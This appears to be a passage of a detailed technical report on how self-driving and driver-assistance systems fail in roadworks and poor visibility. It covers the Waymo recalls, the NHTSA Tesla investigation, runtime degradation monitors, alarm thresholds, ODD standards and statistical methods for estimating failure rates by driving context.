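A car using the models wouldn't necessarily crash in three roadworks out of four, because a safe path in a different lane from the driver's would still count as a failure. Fifty pixels can also be a few centimetres near the bonnet or many metres near the horizon. In the scenes that Liao and colleagues sorted into eight types of failure, only about 9 per cent of the predicted paths hit anything. The models also never controlled a car, so they couldn't correct a poor path as the car got closer.

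In the study, one model, Qwen2.5-VL, missed the end of the path by an average of 286 pixels on ROADWork and 106 on nuScenes, though the two datasets used different cameras. The study doesn't give a failure rate for ordinary streets, so it's unclear how much of the difficulty comes from the roadworks. The largest errors came at dead ends and on turns through a work zone. As in the ROADWork path tests, the models did worst where the correct route differed most from driving on.

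More training on roadworks improved detection but not path planning. When Liao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL on ROADWork, the distance between its paths and the driver's, averaged over the eight types of failure, rose from about 146 pixels to 208. Developers have since replaced most of these models, and newer ones may plan better.

### Waymo's roadworks recall

In June 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 automated driving systems, all those able to drive on motorways without a person at the wheel. Its filing with NHTSA describes two groups of incidents. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs and entered roadworks. Waymo restricted motorway driving until it had made some operational changes. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closure and entered lanes where crews were working.

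In ABC7 Los Angeles' *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026), a passenger described a ride on Highway 101 that month. He said the car went through the cones and immediately sped up. The acceleration would make sense if the software had identified the road as an open motorway, but he could not know what it had detected.

According to the filing, the cars in Phoenix did not recognise the closure signs. For the Bay Area, its "and/or" leaves open whether the software failed to recognise the roadworks or ranked another hazard above them. The repair depends on which it was, because a better detector would not correct the ranking, and a better ranking would not help with roadworks the software had not recognised.

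Waymo restricted motorway driving again on 19 May and decided on a recall on 8 June. The new software is meant to recognise roadworks better, give them higher priority and slow the car down when it may be in a work zone. The update addresses both possible causes, so it can't be used to tell which one was responsible in May. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures in advance, which would have helped in Phoenix, where the roadworks were planned. It began installing the software on 16 June, returned to motorways on 25 June and finished the update by 29 June.

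The filing doesn't say how many closures Waymo's cars handled correctly, so the thirteen wrong entries could represent a high error rate or a low one. Twelve of the thirteen happened on two days, which suggests that the errors depended on context. Several cars with the same software probably met the same closure, or similar ones, and made the same mistake.

The problem recurred in the autumn. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the state's motor vehicle department barred Waymo from all California motorways on 11 November. The department cited three robotaxis that entered a roadworks closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another that tried to pass police cars deliberately slowing traffic. Waymo then paused motorway driving in its other markets.

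Later that month Waymo filed two more recalls, one for closed motorway lanes and one for junctions where a person directs traffic. According to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, the company was still working on a remedy for the closed lanes and said the problem had caused no collisions or injuries. The June update did not end the failures. It may have made them rarer, but nobody outside Waymo can tell without knowing how many closures the cars handled correctly before and after it.

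### The Fairfield crash

Advance notice of planned closures can't help with closures that police set up after a crash. On the night of 13 October 2026, officers had closed four lanes of Interstate 80 at Fairfield, California, to investigate a fatal collision. CBS News' *Video shows Tesla hit CHP car on I-80 in Fairfield* reports that a Tesla drove through the flares and cones at motorway speed and hit a patrol car, seriously injuring the two officers inside. Several emergency vehicles at the scene had their lights flashing.

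The driver told investigators that he had been asleep and that the car was in Full Self-Driving mode. Despite its name, this is a driver-assistance system, so he was responsible for watching the road. If his account is accurate, the system failed to respond to a closure that most drivers would have noticed from far away. It would still be unclear whether the system failed to detect the flares and cones or detected them and drove on.

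The driver's statement is the main evidence that the system was on. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* notes that investigators have not independently confirmed it, and that the police have not released the car's model or software version. The driver injured two people, so he has a reason to blame the car. The car's data logs could show whether the system was on and what it was doing before the impact.

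## Why a system may not notice that it cannot see

A car that can no longer perceive the road properly may still be safe if it detects the problem early enough to slow down or alert the driver. Engineers call this degradation detection, and call the software that does it a runtime monitor because it runs while the car is driving.

Missed objects are hard to notice because a detector lists only what it has found. On a clear, empty road, the list of vehicles ahead is empty. In fog, the list may also be empty when a broken-down lorry is 60 metres away, and the planner then receives the same input in both cases. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal point out in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) that a miss leaves no trace while the system is running. A false detection, by contrast, leaves a box that another sensor or the next camera frame can contradict. To find misses, a monitor needs evidence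 from outside the list of objects.

### Checking the image

The simplest monitors measure the picture itself. Low contrast everywhere suggests fog, a large area of pixels at their maximum value suggests glare, and a patch that stays still while the scene moves past suggests dirt on the lens. These checks don't depend on what is on the road, and they work well for severe problems such as a lens covered in mud.

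Image-quality checks miss clear pictures that the recogniser handles badly, such as a legible stop sign in an unusual place. A score averaged over the whole image can also miss a small defect. A distant pedestrian 20 pixels wide and 50 pixels high fills about 0.05 per cent of a two-megapixel picture, so a drop of water covering that pedestrian barely changes the average. The checks can also raise false alarms, because an unlit country road has little contrast even through a clean lens.

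Aher (2026), in *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis*, trained a network to estimate the severity of twelve camera problems, each from 0 to 1, and combined them into a health score:

H = (1 − s₁)^k₁ × (1 − s₂)^k₂ × … × (1 − s₁₂)^k₁₂

Here s is the severity of a problem and k is a weight that Aher chose to reflect how dangerous the problem is. A healthy camera scores close to 1, and anything below 0.6 counts as critical. A blocked lens has a weight of 1.84, so a blockage of severity 0.5 lowers the score to 0.28 even if nothing else is wrong. In the same case, subtracting the average of the twelve severities from 1 would give 0.96, which is close to a healthy camera's score.

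Aher then degraded clean driving images in steps and compared the monitor with a separate object detector. Seven of the twelve problems eventually cut the detector's mAP by at least a fifth, and the monitor gave a warning before that point for all seven. Three standard image-quality scores and the detector's own average confidence gave no early warning. But the monitor also raised an alarm for the other five problems, so it warned early partly because it raised alarms easily. It had also been trained on the same kinds of artificial damage.

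The monitor did fairly well on pictures of real weather that were new to it. On DAWN, a collection of about 1,000 road pictures taken in fog, rain, snow and sand, it recognised fog, rain and snow with a balanced accuracy (which gives each category equal weight) of 84.2 per cent. Aher reports no false-alarm rate for real driving, and DAWN cannot be used to measure one for clear days because all its pictures show bad weather.

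### Comparing sensors and models

If radar detects a solid object 60 metres ahead and the camera shows an open road, at least one of them is wrong, and the car can slow down without knowing which. Comparing sensors catches problems that affect only one of them, such as glare, which does not disturb radar, but it can't catch an object that both miss. Because some contexts are hard for both sensors, joint misses are more common than they would be if the sensors failed independently. Some disagreement is normal, because radar picks up overhead signs and other harmless metal, so a monitor that treated every mismatch as a fault would raise alarms constantly.

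When Tesla began moving to cameras alone in 2021, it gave up the ability to check them against radar. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes Elon Musk as saying that vision had become so good that radar lowered the signal-to-noise ratio. He may have been right about ordinary driving, since an extra sensor can make detection worse if its data is poorly combined with the rest. But even if radar doesn't improve detection on a clear day, it can still reveal that the cameras have failed in fog.

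A car with only cameras can run several networks on the same image and treat disagreement between them as a warning. Vassilev and colleagues tested five detectors on a clear-day approach to a stop sign partly hidden by an ambulance, and found that their outputs disagreed widely during the approach. But at the point where the car had to start braking, the detectors' average confidence was close to zero, so all five missed the sign and there was no disagreement to serve as a warning. They could disagree only once some of them had begun to detect the sign, which was too late for the car to stop.

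### Comparing with the training data and the last few seconds

A monitor can also measure how much an input differs from the training data. A network converts each image into a long list of numbers, called features, and engineers record where the features of ordinary training images lie. If a new image's features lie far from all of these, the monitor raises an alarm. This can flag the first snow a car encounters or a camera fault that nobody anticipated.

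But a scene's unfamiliarity is an unreliable sign of whether the detector will fail. A carnival float in bright sunshine may be far from the training data and still easy to detect. If the training set contains plenty of snow, a snow-covered sign looks familiar even though nobody could read it. In Aher's experiment, a score based on unfamiliarity gave warning before the detector failed, but less than half as far in advance as the specialised monitor did. Its correlation with the detector's performance was 0.60, compared with 0.90 for the detector's own confidence. Confidence fell along with performance in that test, but too late to serve as a warning, and under distribution shift it may not fall at all.

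*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) instead presents a method that learns human-readable rules about the operating conditions in which perception is untrustworthy, and uses them as a monitor. An engineer can check such a rule more easily than a distance between lists of numbers. The car still has to recognise when a rule applies, which can be hard if the rule depends on the weather. Taylor and colleagues wanted to adjust their detector to the weather, but their camera-only weather estimators could not reliably identify fog.

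A monitor can compare frames over time to find changes that have no physical explanation. If a car ahead disappears between two frames and no exit or other vehicle accounts for it, the detector has probably lost it. A monitor can also track the distance at which the detector first finds vehicles. If that distance drops from 150 metres to 50 over a few minutes, visibility has probably worsened. Neither check helps with an object that the detector never found, because a steady miss produces no change between frames. Gradually thickening fog is also difficult to detect, because each frame closely resembles the last.

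### Why most alarms may be false

Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms if degraded driving is rare. Suppose that 0.1 per cent of driving time is degraded, and that the monitor flags 95 per cent of that time and 1 per cent of the rest. In 100,000 minutes of driving:

- Degraded minutes: 100, of which the monitor flags 95
- Other minutes: 99,900, of which it flags 999
- Share of flagged minutes that are really degraded: 95 / (95 + 999) ≈ 8.7%

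If each flagged minute counts as one alarm, a person who drives an hour a day gets a false alarm about every 100 minutes of driving, or roughly every second day, and a real alarm about every two and a half weeks. But in a foggy valley where 5 per cent of driving is degraded, 83 per cent of the same monitor's alarms would be real.

Test results can look much better than this because researchers include so many difficult cases. *Lost in Fog* (2026) tests an alarm for a driving model that explains its decisions in words. The alarm goes off when artificial fog changes the explanation, and a case counts as unsafe if the fog moves the planned path by more than 5 metres.

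| Artificial fog | Unsafe cases caught | False alarms in other cases | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 76.5% | 3.7% | 81.9% |
| Heavy | 60.0% | 10.2% | 84.1% |

In heavy fog, the alarm caught a smaller share of unsafe cases than in light fog and gave false alarms in a larger share of safe ones. A larger share of its alarms were still correct because more of the heavy-fog cases were unsafe, about 47 per cent compared with 18 per cent in light fog, judging from the figures. If only 0.1 per cent of cases were unsafe, about 2 per cent of alarms would be correct at the light-fog rates. The method also needs the same scene with and without fog, which a car on the road never has, and the paper does not claim that the method could work there.

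### Choosing the alarm threshold

A monitor usually produces a score, and engineers choose the level at which it triggers an alarm. Raising that level reduces false alarms but makes the monitor miss more real problems. The next table continues the example with 100 degraded minutes in 100,000. It assumes that the monitor's scores follow bell curves of equal width in normal and degraded driving, spaced to give the 95 and 1 per cent in the second row.

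| Normal minutes flagged | Degraded minutes caught | Degraded minutes missed | False-alarm minutes | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | 1 | 4,995 | 2% |
| 1% | 95% | 5 | 999 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 81% | 19 | 100 | 45% |
| 0.01% | 60% | 40 | 10 | 86% |

A monitor whose alarms are mostly correct therefore misses a large share of the degraded driving. Changing the threshold only selects a different row of the table, while a better monitor would move the two curves further apart.

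The best row depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Taylor and colleagues propose a rule for deciding which of a detector's boxes to keep, and it applies equally well to warnings. If a miss is λ times as harmful as a false alarm, the system should act whenever the probability of a real problem is at least 1/(1 + λ). When that probability is 8.7 per cent, the system should raise an alarm if a miss is more than about 10.5 times as harmful as a false alarm. That threshold seems low when a missed warning could kill someone and a false one only displays a message. But the rule assumes that the harm from each false alarm is fixed, whereas drivers who have learned to ignore the message may also ignore the real warning.

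Taylor and colleagues also measured the trade-off on real images, using the confidence threshold of an object detector instead of a separate monitor. When they set a threshold for each kind of weather in DAWN, the detector missed just under 20 per cent of objects and made between 1.6 and 6.2 false detections per image. With a single threshold for all weather, it missed 25 per cent of objects in fog. With a threshold set on clear daytime images from BDD100K, it missed 28 to 36 per cent of objects at night. Lowering that threshold enough to meet the 20 per cent target for missed objects produced 43 to 117 false detections per image, which would make a car almost undrivable if it braked for them all.

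This trade-off has already been a nuisance to American drivers. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) closes an investigation covering about 695,000 Teslas, after reports of cars slowing suddenly for no apparent reason, often on sunny roads with shadows. The investigation found roughly 25,900 incidents but no crashes. Cars typically lost 10 to 20 mph in one to three seconds, and drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking. Some of the data were consistent with a link to the switch from radar to cameras alone. After software updates in 2022, reports fell to 45 in 2024 and 19 in 2025.

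Those incidents involved false braking rather than false visibility warnings, but they show why a carmaker might want its software to react less readily. If Tesla achieved this partly by raising thresholds, its software could have missed some real hazards. NHTSA has since asked the company what trade-offs it observed when it reduced false braking related to poor visibility.

### How far the car travels during a takeover

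A correct warning helps only if the driver has time to act on it. At 120 km/h a car covers 33 metres every second. Takeover times vary widely, but a driver who is watching the road might respond in two seconds, after 67 metres. One who has to look up from a phone and make sense of the scene might need five seconds, or 167 metres. Hard braking then takes another 77 metres on dry asphalt, by the formula that Vassilev and colleagues use. On wet asphalt it takes roughly 95 to 145 metres if the friction coefficient is between 0.4 and 0.6, which is more typical than the 0.25 they assume. A five-second takeover followed by hard braking therefore needs at least 244 metres.

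A car travelling at 120 km/h in fog with 50 metres' visibility reaches an obstacle 1.5 seconds after it comes into view. A monitor that waits for signs of trouble around a particular obstacle will respond too late, so it has to respond to the fog itself, before any obstacle appears.

Drivers can see fog without a warning, and those using a driver-assistance system are responsible for watching for it. But a car that continues smoothly at its set speed gives no sign that its detector has stopped finding vehicles. Digital Trends describes how drivers become less vigilant when a system handles routine driving well, an effect researchers call automation complacency.

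Driver monitoring can shorten takeover times by keeping the driver's eyes on the road. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reproduces release notes from November 2026. According to these notes, Tesla improved monitoring of drivers wearing hats or sunglasses but made monitoring less strict in its faster driving profiles. The first change should help drivers respond sooner, but the second could delay their response.

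### The Tesla visibility investigation

On 28 November 2023 a Tesla using Full Self-Driving was in a fatal crash in reduced visibility. Tesla reported the crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to its degradation detection the next day. On 17 October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation of about 2.4 million vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian, in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust.

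By March 2026 the count had risen to nine incidents, still with one death. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the first stage on 18 March, concludes that in the crashes it reviewed the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar surroundings in which the system did not recognise the problem or warned too late. In each of those, it had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. A check that compares detections over time might have caught the loss of a tracked vehicle, but would not have caught a vehicle that was never detected.

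The same day, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis of an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. TTNews' *NHTSA Escalates Safety Probe of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving'* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report, says this step could provide the basis for a recall. In 2024 NHTSA described the problem as a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility, but it now describes it more precisely as a failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver.

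Tesla estimated that its update might have affected three of the nine incidents if it had been installed at the time. This does not mean the update would have prevented those three crashes, and it apparently would not have changed the other six. In the document opening its engineering analysis, NHTSA raises concerns about the system both as Tesla first deployed it and as later updated. In March the agency did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

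Tesla also claimed, on an earnings call in April 2025, that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation that glare causes in its cameras. If this means using the camera sensor's raw readings, as the name suggests, it could preserve differences in brightness that ordinary image processing discards. It could not recover detail from pixels already at their maximum, and it would do little in dense fog or dust. NHTSA has asked Tesla for a technical description and test results, and has asked whether the new capability led it to change its alarm thresholds. A higher threshold would be reasonable if the cameras do cope with glare, but dangerous if Tesla has overestimated them.

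The nine incidents are not a complete count. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying relevant crashes consistently, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. A letter from Senator Markey's office adds that a crash severe enough to destroy a car's communication system may send Tesla no data, so the missing crashes could include some of the worst. Outsiders have even less information because the federal crash records are redacted (Hill and Parkinson, 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*).

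NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a 24-question letter dated 2 July, asks for much of the missing information. NHTSA wants counts of correct, false and missed alarms, the alarm thresholds, and the time between the last visibility alert and each crash. It also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. These changes would make the alert less annoying but also easier to miss. NHTSA also requests the tests behind an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". Those tests might show how much Tesla knew about the limits of using cameras alone.

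The letter also quotes public statements that could lead drivers to expect too much of the system, including a Tesla post saying it "can drive in whiteout conditions". According to NHTSA, the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had exceeded the system's abilities, or that they were responsible for stepping in.

Even full answers to NHTSA's letter would not give a failure rate for fog or glare. NHTSA asked for monthly mileage by driving mode and vehicle model but not by visibility, so the miles driven in each condition would still be unknown. The letter also treats ordinary rain and darkness as conditions that wipers and headlights can overcome, so crashes in those conditions may not be counted.

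NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the questions, including those on photon counting, driver alerts and the individual crashes. As far as public records show, NHTSA had neither announced a recall nor closed the investigation by early December 2026.

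## Measuring failure rates context by context

NHTSA can't calculate a failure rate from its nine Tesla crashes in poor visibility without knowing how many miles the cars drove in those conditions. Engineers first have to choose the contexts and define a failure. They then count the failures and miles driven in each context, calculate the rate and its margin of error, and compare it with human drivers' rate in the same context.

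### Counting failures at lane closures

Suppose a robotaxi company wants to know how often its cars drive into closed lanes. It could count every entry that no worker or police officer directed, which would measure the whole car. To measure perception alone, it could count the closures that the software hadn't reported by the time the car needed to brake, much as Vassilev and colleagues did with stop signs. The company should write down its definition before looking at the results. Otherwise somebody who knows which answer makes the rate look better will have to decide whether to count a car that stopped with its front wheels between the cones.

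The list of closures has to come from a source other than the cars' own software. Say the cars encounter 200 closures and detect 180 of them. They wrongly enter 3 of the closures they detected and 10 of the ones they missed. The true failure rate is 13 in 200, or 6.5 per cent, but a log of detected closures would give 3 in 180, or 1.7 per cent. Road agencies' permits can supply a fuller list, and so can people who review a random sample of the video.

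Closures are also a better unit of exposure than miles. If car A encounters 40 closures in 10,000 miles and enters 2, while car B encounters 400 in the same distance and enters 8, B fails four times as often per mile, but it fails at 2 per cent of closures and A at 5 per cent. Lohn describes a similar distinction in IEC 61508, a general safety standard that sets limits per hour for equipment in continuous use and limits per use for equipment needed only occasionally. For low sun, minutes would be a sensible unit.

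Small counts leave a lot of uncertainty, which a 95 per cent confidence interval expresses. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate at least 95 times in 100. The interval runs from 0.6 to 16.9 per cent for car A and from 0.9 to 3.9 per cent for car B, so A could easily have the lower true rate.

The human benchmark should come from the same closures. A roadside camera could record how many human drivers enter the closed lanes at the same sites and times, so that a confusing layout affects both sides of the comparison. National averages are a poor substitute and are uncertain. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, cites an estimate that 25 per cent of injuries and 60 per cent of crashes may go unreported. National averages also change over time, and the American death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

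### Context lists in the standards

Engineers can take their contexts from published standards. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), or ISO 34503, sets out how to describe the operational design domain of an automated driving system. It drew on a British list, PAS 1883, published as Khastgir's *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020). The list's main headings are scenery, environmental conditions, and moving elements such as traffic. Scenery includes roadworks, construction detours and temporary signs. BSI has since turned PAS 1883 into *Operational design domain implementation of BS ISO 34503:2023 guide* (2025), which explains how to use the international standard.

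Khastgir gives numerical boundaries for some conditions, though users may choose different ones for rain.

| Condition | Boundaries in the 2020 list |
|---|---|
| Light, moderate and heavy rain | below 2.5, 2.5 to 7.6, and 7.6 to 50 mm per hour |
| Light, moderate and heavy snowfall | visibility above 1 km, 0.5 to 1 km, and below 0.5 km |
| Day and night | above 2,000 lux and below 1 lux |

With shared boundaries, two companies that report results for "heavy rain" mean roughly the same thing, but they also have to measure it in the same way. Rain can vary within seconds and over tens of metres, so a car may be in a downpour while the nearest gauge records a drizzle. The list therefore requires users to state the period and area over which they measured the rain.

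The snow categories are less useful for perception, because they depend on how far a person can see through falling snow. Khastgir notes that the effect on a car may depend more on how quickly snow builds up on surfaces. The list has entries for snow on the road and for lane markings, but none for markings hidden by snow, which was the problem on the ploughed motorway in Minnesota. Users may add their own entries, and it would be sensible to add one for hidden markings.

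Khastgir also advises developers to consider combinations of weather conditions and warns that a simple checklist may not capture how the entries depend on one another. If a company ticks both "motorways" and "rain", a reader can't tell whether the car is designed for motorways in the rain.

ISO 34503 describes contexts but not how to test a car in them. A public draft, ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2022), calls for comparing the set of test scenarios with the description of the domain to see how much of it the tests cover. The draft also notes that no description will include everything a car may encounter where it is used.

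Another standard, ISO 21448, starts from hazards instead of surroundings. Published as ISO's *Road vehicles* (2022), it covers hazards caused by a system's inadequate specification or performance, even though nothing has broken. A triggering condition is a feature of the surroundings that sets off such a hazard. FAME's glossary entry *Triggering condition* (2024), which refers to the standard, gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. One context can include several triggering conditions. In heavy snow, for example, packed snow can cover a sign and flakes can produce false lidar points.

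Engineers who follow ISO 21448 assess whether the system's response to the triggering conditions is acceptable. If it isn't, they can modify the system or restrict its use. To estimate the risk numerically, they need to know how often a condition occurs and how likely the system is to respond dangerously. If a car encounters one snow-covered sign per 500 miles of driving in snow and misses a fifth of them, it misses one per 2,500 miles of driving in snow. Identifying the conditions is harder. In the Munich master's thesis *Developing a Tool-Assisted Approach for Triggering Condition Analysis with ISO 21448 Compliance*, Wan (2025) finds that no mature method exists for doing this systematically.

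### The rule of three

A car that has never failed in a context may still have a high failure rate there, if it has not been there often. Let p be the chance that the car fails at any one closure. If closures are independent, the chance that it passes n of them without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

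When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, the 95 per cent upper bound on a car's failure rate is about 3/n after n closures without a failure. After 300 such closures, the upper bound is 1 per cent. Showing that a car fails at fewer than one closure in 1,000 takes 3,000 closures without a failure.

Kalra and Paddock apply the same reasoning to deaths, treating each mile as a trial. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so the number of miles that automated cars must drive without a death is

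n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million

RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) gives the same figure of 275 million miles, but it also gives a rounded rate of one death per 100 million miles, which would require 300 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. At the same pace, a fleet of 3,871 cars, the number of systems Waymo recalled in June 2026, would take about four months.

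The table shows how many miles Kalra and Paddock calculate for other kinds of failure and for stricter tests.

| What the test has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, if no failures occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's own rate to within 20%, if it is similar to the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
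| Rate lower than the human rate, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The precision in the second row requires (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 failures. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, cars would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles to record 96 deaths. The third row allows for random variation, so that a car that really is 20 per cent safer has an 80 per cent chance of passing.

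The 275 million miles is a minimum because it assumes no deaths. Even a car with half the human death rate has only a 22 per cent chance of driving that far without a death. If one death occurs, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles.

The calculation also assumes that neither the car nor the way people use it changes during the test. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a system safety mailing list, quotes Lorenzo Strigini, who considers the RAND conclusion right for anyone whose only evidence is accident-free driving and points out this assumption. Strictly, a company that updates its software every few weeks would have to restart the test after each update or show that the update has not made anything worse.

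### Getting enough exposure in a rare context

If a context makes up 0.1 per cent of driving, cars have to cover 275 billion miles of ordinary driving to collect 275 million in that context. People in the United States drive that far in about a month, but the fleet of 3,871 cars would take more than 300 years. The requirement would be lower if human drivers also do worse in that context. If their death rate there were ten times the average, 27.5 billion miles would be enough, which would still take the fleet more than 30 years.

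Companies can avoid most of this mileage by sending cars into the context on purpose. Targeted testing can't establish the death rate, because that would still take 275 million miles in the context. But 3,000 closures is realistic for a large fleet, and Ghosh and colleagues found some 5,000 work zones for their dataset. The closures have to be different, because if a car passes the same one 3,000 times, the rule of three applies only to that closure. Test crews may also prefer tidy sites with easy access. And if engineers adjust the software after each failure and return to the same sites, a later success may only mean that they have tuned the software to those sites.

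Simulation can quickly produce a million snowy closures, but the rule of three then bounds only the failure rate in the simulator. If the simulator leaves out the kinds of closure that make up 5 per cent of real ones, the true failure rate could be close to 5 per cent even after a million perfect runs. Simulators also get snow itself partly wrong. Yang and Bos point out that simulations of lidar in snow mostly model the falling flakes and leave out the snow that settles on vehicles and surroundings. In such simulations, detection typically gets steadily worse as the snow gets heavier, but in Yang and Bos's own recordings it got better.

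A company can also count less serious events, which happen more often. Human drivers have about 174 reported crashes for every death, so comparing crash rates takes far fewer miles than comparing death rates. For a context that makes up 0.1 per cent of driving, that comparison would still take 1.6 billion miles in total. Hard braking and missed detections happen even more often than crashes.

A less serious event is a good substitute for deaths only if the ratio between the two stays the same. Suppose that one crash in 174 kills someone on average, but one in 50 does in motorway roadworks, where crews are on foot. A car with an average crash rate in those roadworks would then cause about 3.5 times the average number of deaths per mile. Automated cars may also differ from human drivers in their mix of minor and serious crashes. Kalra and Paddock cite a study in which Google's test cars seemed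 to have fewer crashes involving only property damage than human drivers did. The cars had driven 1.3 million miles, too few to compare injuries or deaths.

Kalra and Paddock list simulation, scenario tests and pilot studies among the ways to supplement road mileage. They expect uncertainty to remain even with these methods, and recommend regulations that change as evidence comes in.

### Three failures in 50,000 miles

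Suppose a car has driven 50,000 miles in snowy roadworks and failed three times, a rate of 60 failures per million miles. The usual bell-curve approximation works badly for fewer than about 30 failures. Here it would put the expected number of failures between −0.4 and 6.4, but that number can't be negative.

An exact interval uses the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent events. The lower end is the rate at which there is a 2.5 per cent chance of three or more failures, and the upper end is the rate at which there is the same chance of three or fewer. The interval runs from 0.62 to 8.77 expected failures in 50,000 miles, or from 12 to 175 per million miles. The true rate could therefore be anywhere from a fifth of the estimate to almost three times the estimate.

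Even this interval assumes that the failures are independent. If all three happened at one closure on one night, they are closer to a single event, as with the groups of Waymo cars that entered the same roadworks. Counting them as one event in 50,000 miles gives an interval of 0.5 to 111 per million miles.

Statisticians often steady such estimates by pooling, which means borrowing information from other contexts. One way is to express what the other contexts suggest as a Gamma distribution, which acts like a record of earlier driving with a failures in b miles. The combined estimate is

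(a + failures observed) / (b + miles driven)

If the earlier record, called a prior, counts as 1 failure in 500,000 miles, the estimate becomes 4/550,000, or about 7 per million, with a 95 per cent range of 2 to 16. This estimate is also steadier than the unpooled rate. A fourth failure would raise the estimate from 7 to 9 per million and the unpooled rate from 60 to 80.

But much of that steadiness comes from the prior, which counts for ten times as many miles as the real driving. If the car really fails 60 times per million miles in snowy roadworks, it would have about 30 more failures in another 500,000 miles there, and the pooled estimate would still be only 32 per million. Using the prior means assuming that snowy roadworks resemble the contexts it came from, which is what the engineers are trying to find out.

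They can check whether the prior fits. Under this prior, the chance of three or more failures in 50,000 miles is (1/11)³, or 1 in 1,331, which suggests that the context really is worse than the others. A weaker prior, worth 0.1 failures in 50,000 miles, has the same average rate of 2 per million miles but gives an estimate of 31 per million. Because the estimate depends so heavily on the prior, a company that publishes a pooled estimate should publish the raw counts with it.

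### Are the contexts arbitrary, and are there too many?

People have to choose where one context ends and another begins, because there is rarely a natural boundary. The British list classes snow with 490 metres' visibility as heavy and snow with 510 metres' as moderate, though no camera would perform very differently in the two. Each failure rate is still correct for the driving inside its boundaries, just as a death rate for people aged 60 to 69 is correct even though nothing special happens at 70.

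The main danger is choosing the boundaries between contexts after seeing the results. If a car performs equally well in 20 contexts and an engineer tests each one at the 5 per cent level, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will look unusual. A company could also hide a bad context by merging it with a large good one. The company can reduce both problems by fixing the boundaries in advance and then repeating the analysis with different ones. A weakness that appears with only one set of boundaries needs more testing before anyone relies on the finding.

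The number of contexts is a more serious problem. Ten factors with three levels each make 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. A million closures spread evenly over them would give about 17 each, and 17 closures without a failure only show that the failure rate is below about 16 per cent.

Engineers can cover much more by measuring factors two at a time. Any two of the ten factors have nine combinations, so if the million closures were spread evenly, each combination would include about 111,000. Real driving is much less even, but common pairs would still have plenty of data. The drawback is that a failure that needs three factors at once, such as snow, roadworks and darkness, gets averaged with all the driving in snowy roadworks by day.

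A statistical model can estimate failure rates for combinations of conditions that have no data, usually by assuming that the effects multiply. If snow makes failures 5 times as frequent and roadworks make them 10 times as frequent, the model predicts 50 times as many in snowy roadworks. In the invented example of a car that was fine almost everywhere, the true figure was 500 times, so the model would have underestimated the failure rate tenfold in the context that mattered most.

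No list of contexts can be complete. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* describes how ordinary things can combine into a situation that the training data lacks. Any large training set includes stop signs, poles and pedestrians. If a pedestrian rests a hand on the pole of a permanent stop sign, the car should stop and then go when the way is clear. If a road worker is holding the pole, the car has to wait until the worker turns the sign. Koopman considers the number of such combinations infinite for practical purposes. A company can still measure failure rates in the contexts it knows about, provided it also reports the failures that happened outside them.

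### Better lidar detection in heavier snow

A context can also seem to raise or lower failure rates because of something else that changes with it. In the lidar study by Yang and Bos, for example, all five detectors were better at finding cars in heavier snow.

They labelled 30,104 cars in 4,100 frames from Michigan and also used 7,000 frames from the Canadian dataset. They grouped the frames by how many lidar points came from falling snow, setting the boundaries so that each group had a similar number of cars. For Michigan, they used detectors trained on clear weather. The Canadian lidar had 32 beams instead of 64, so they retrained the detectors on half of the Canadian data with the snow filtered out, then tested them on the other half with the snow left in.

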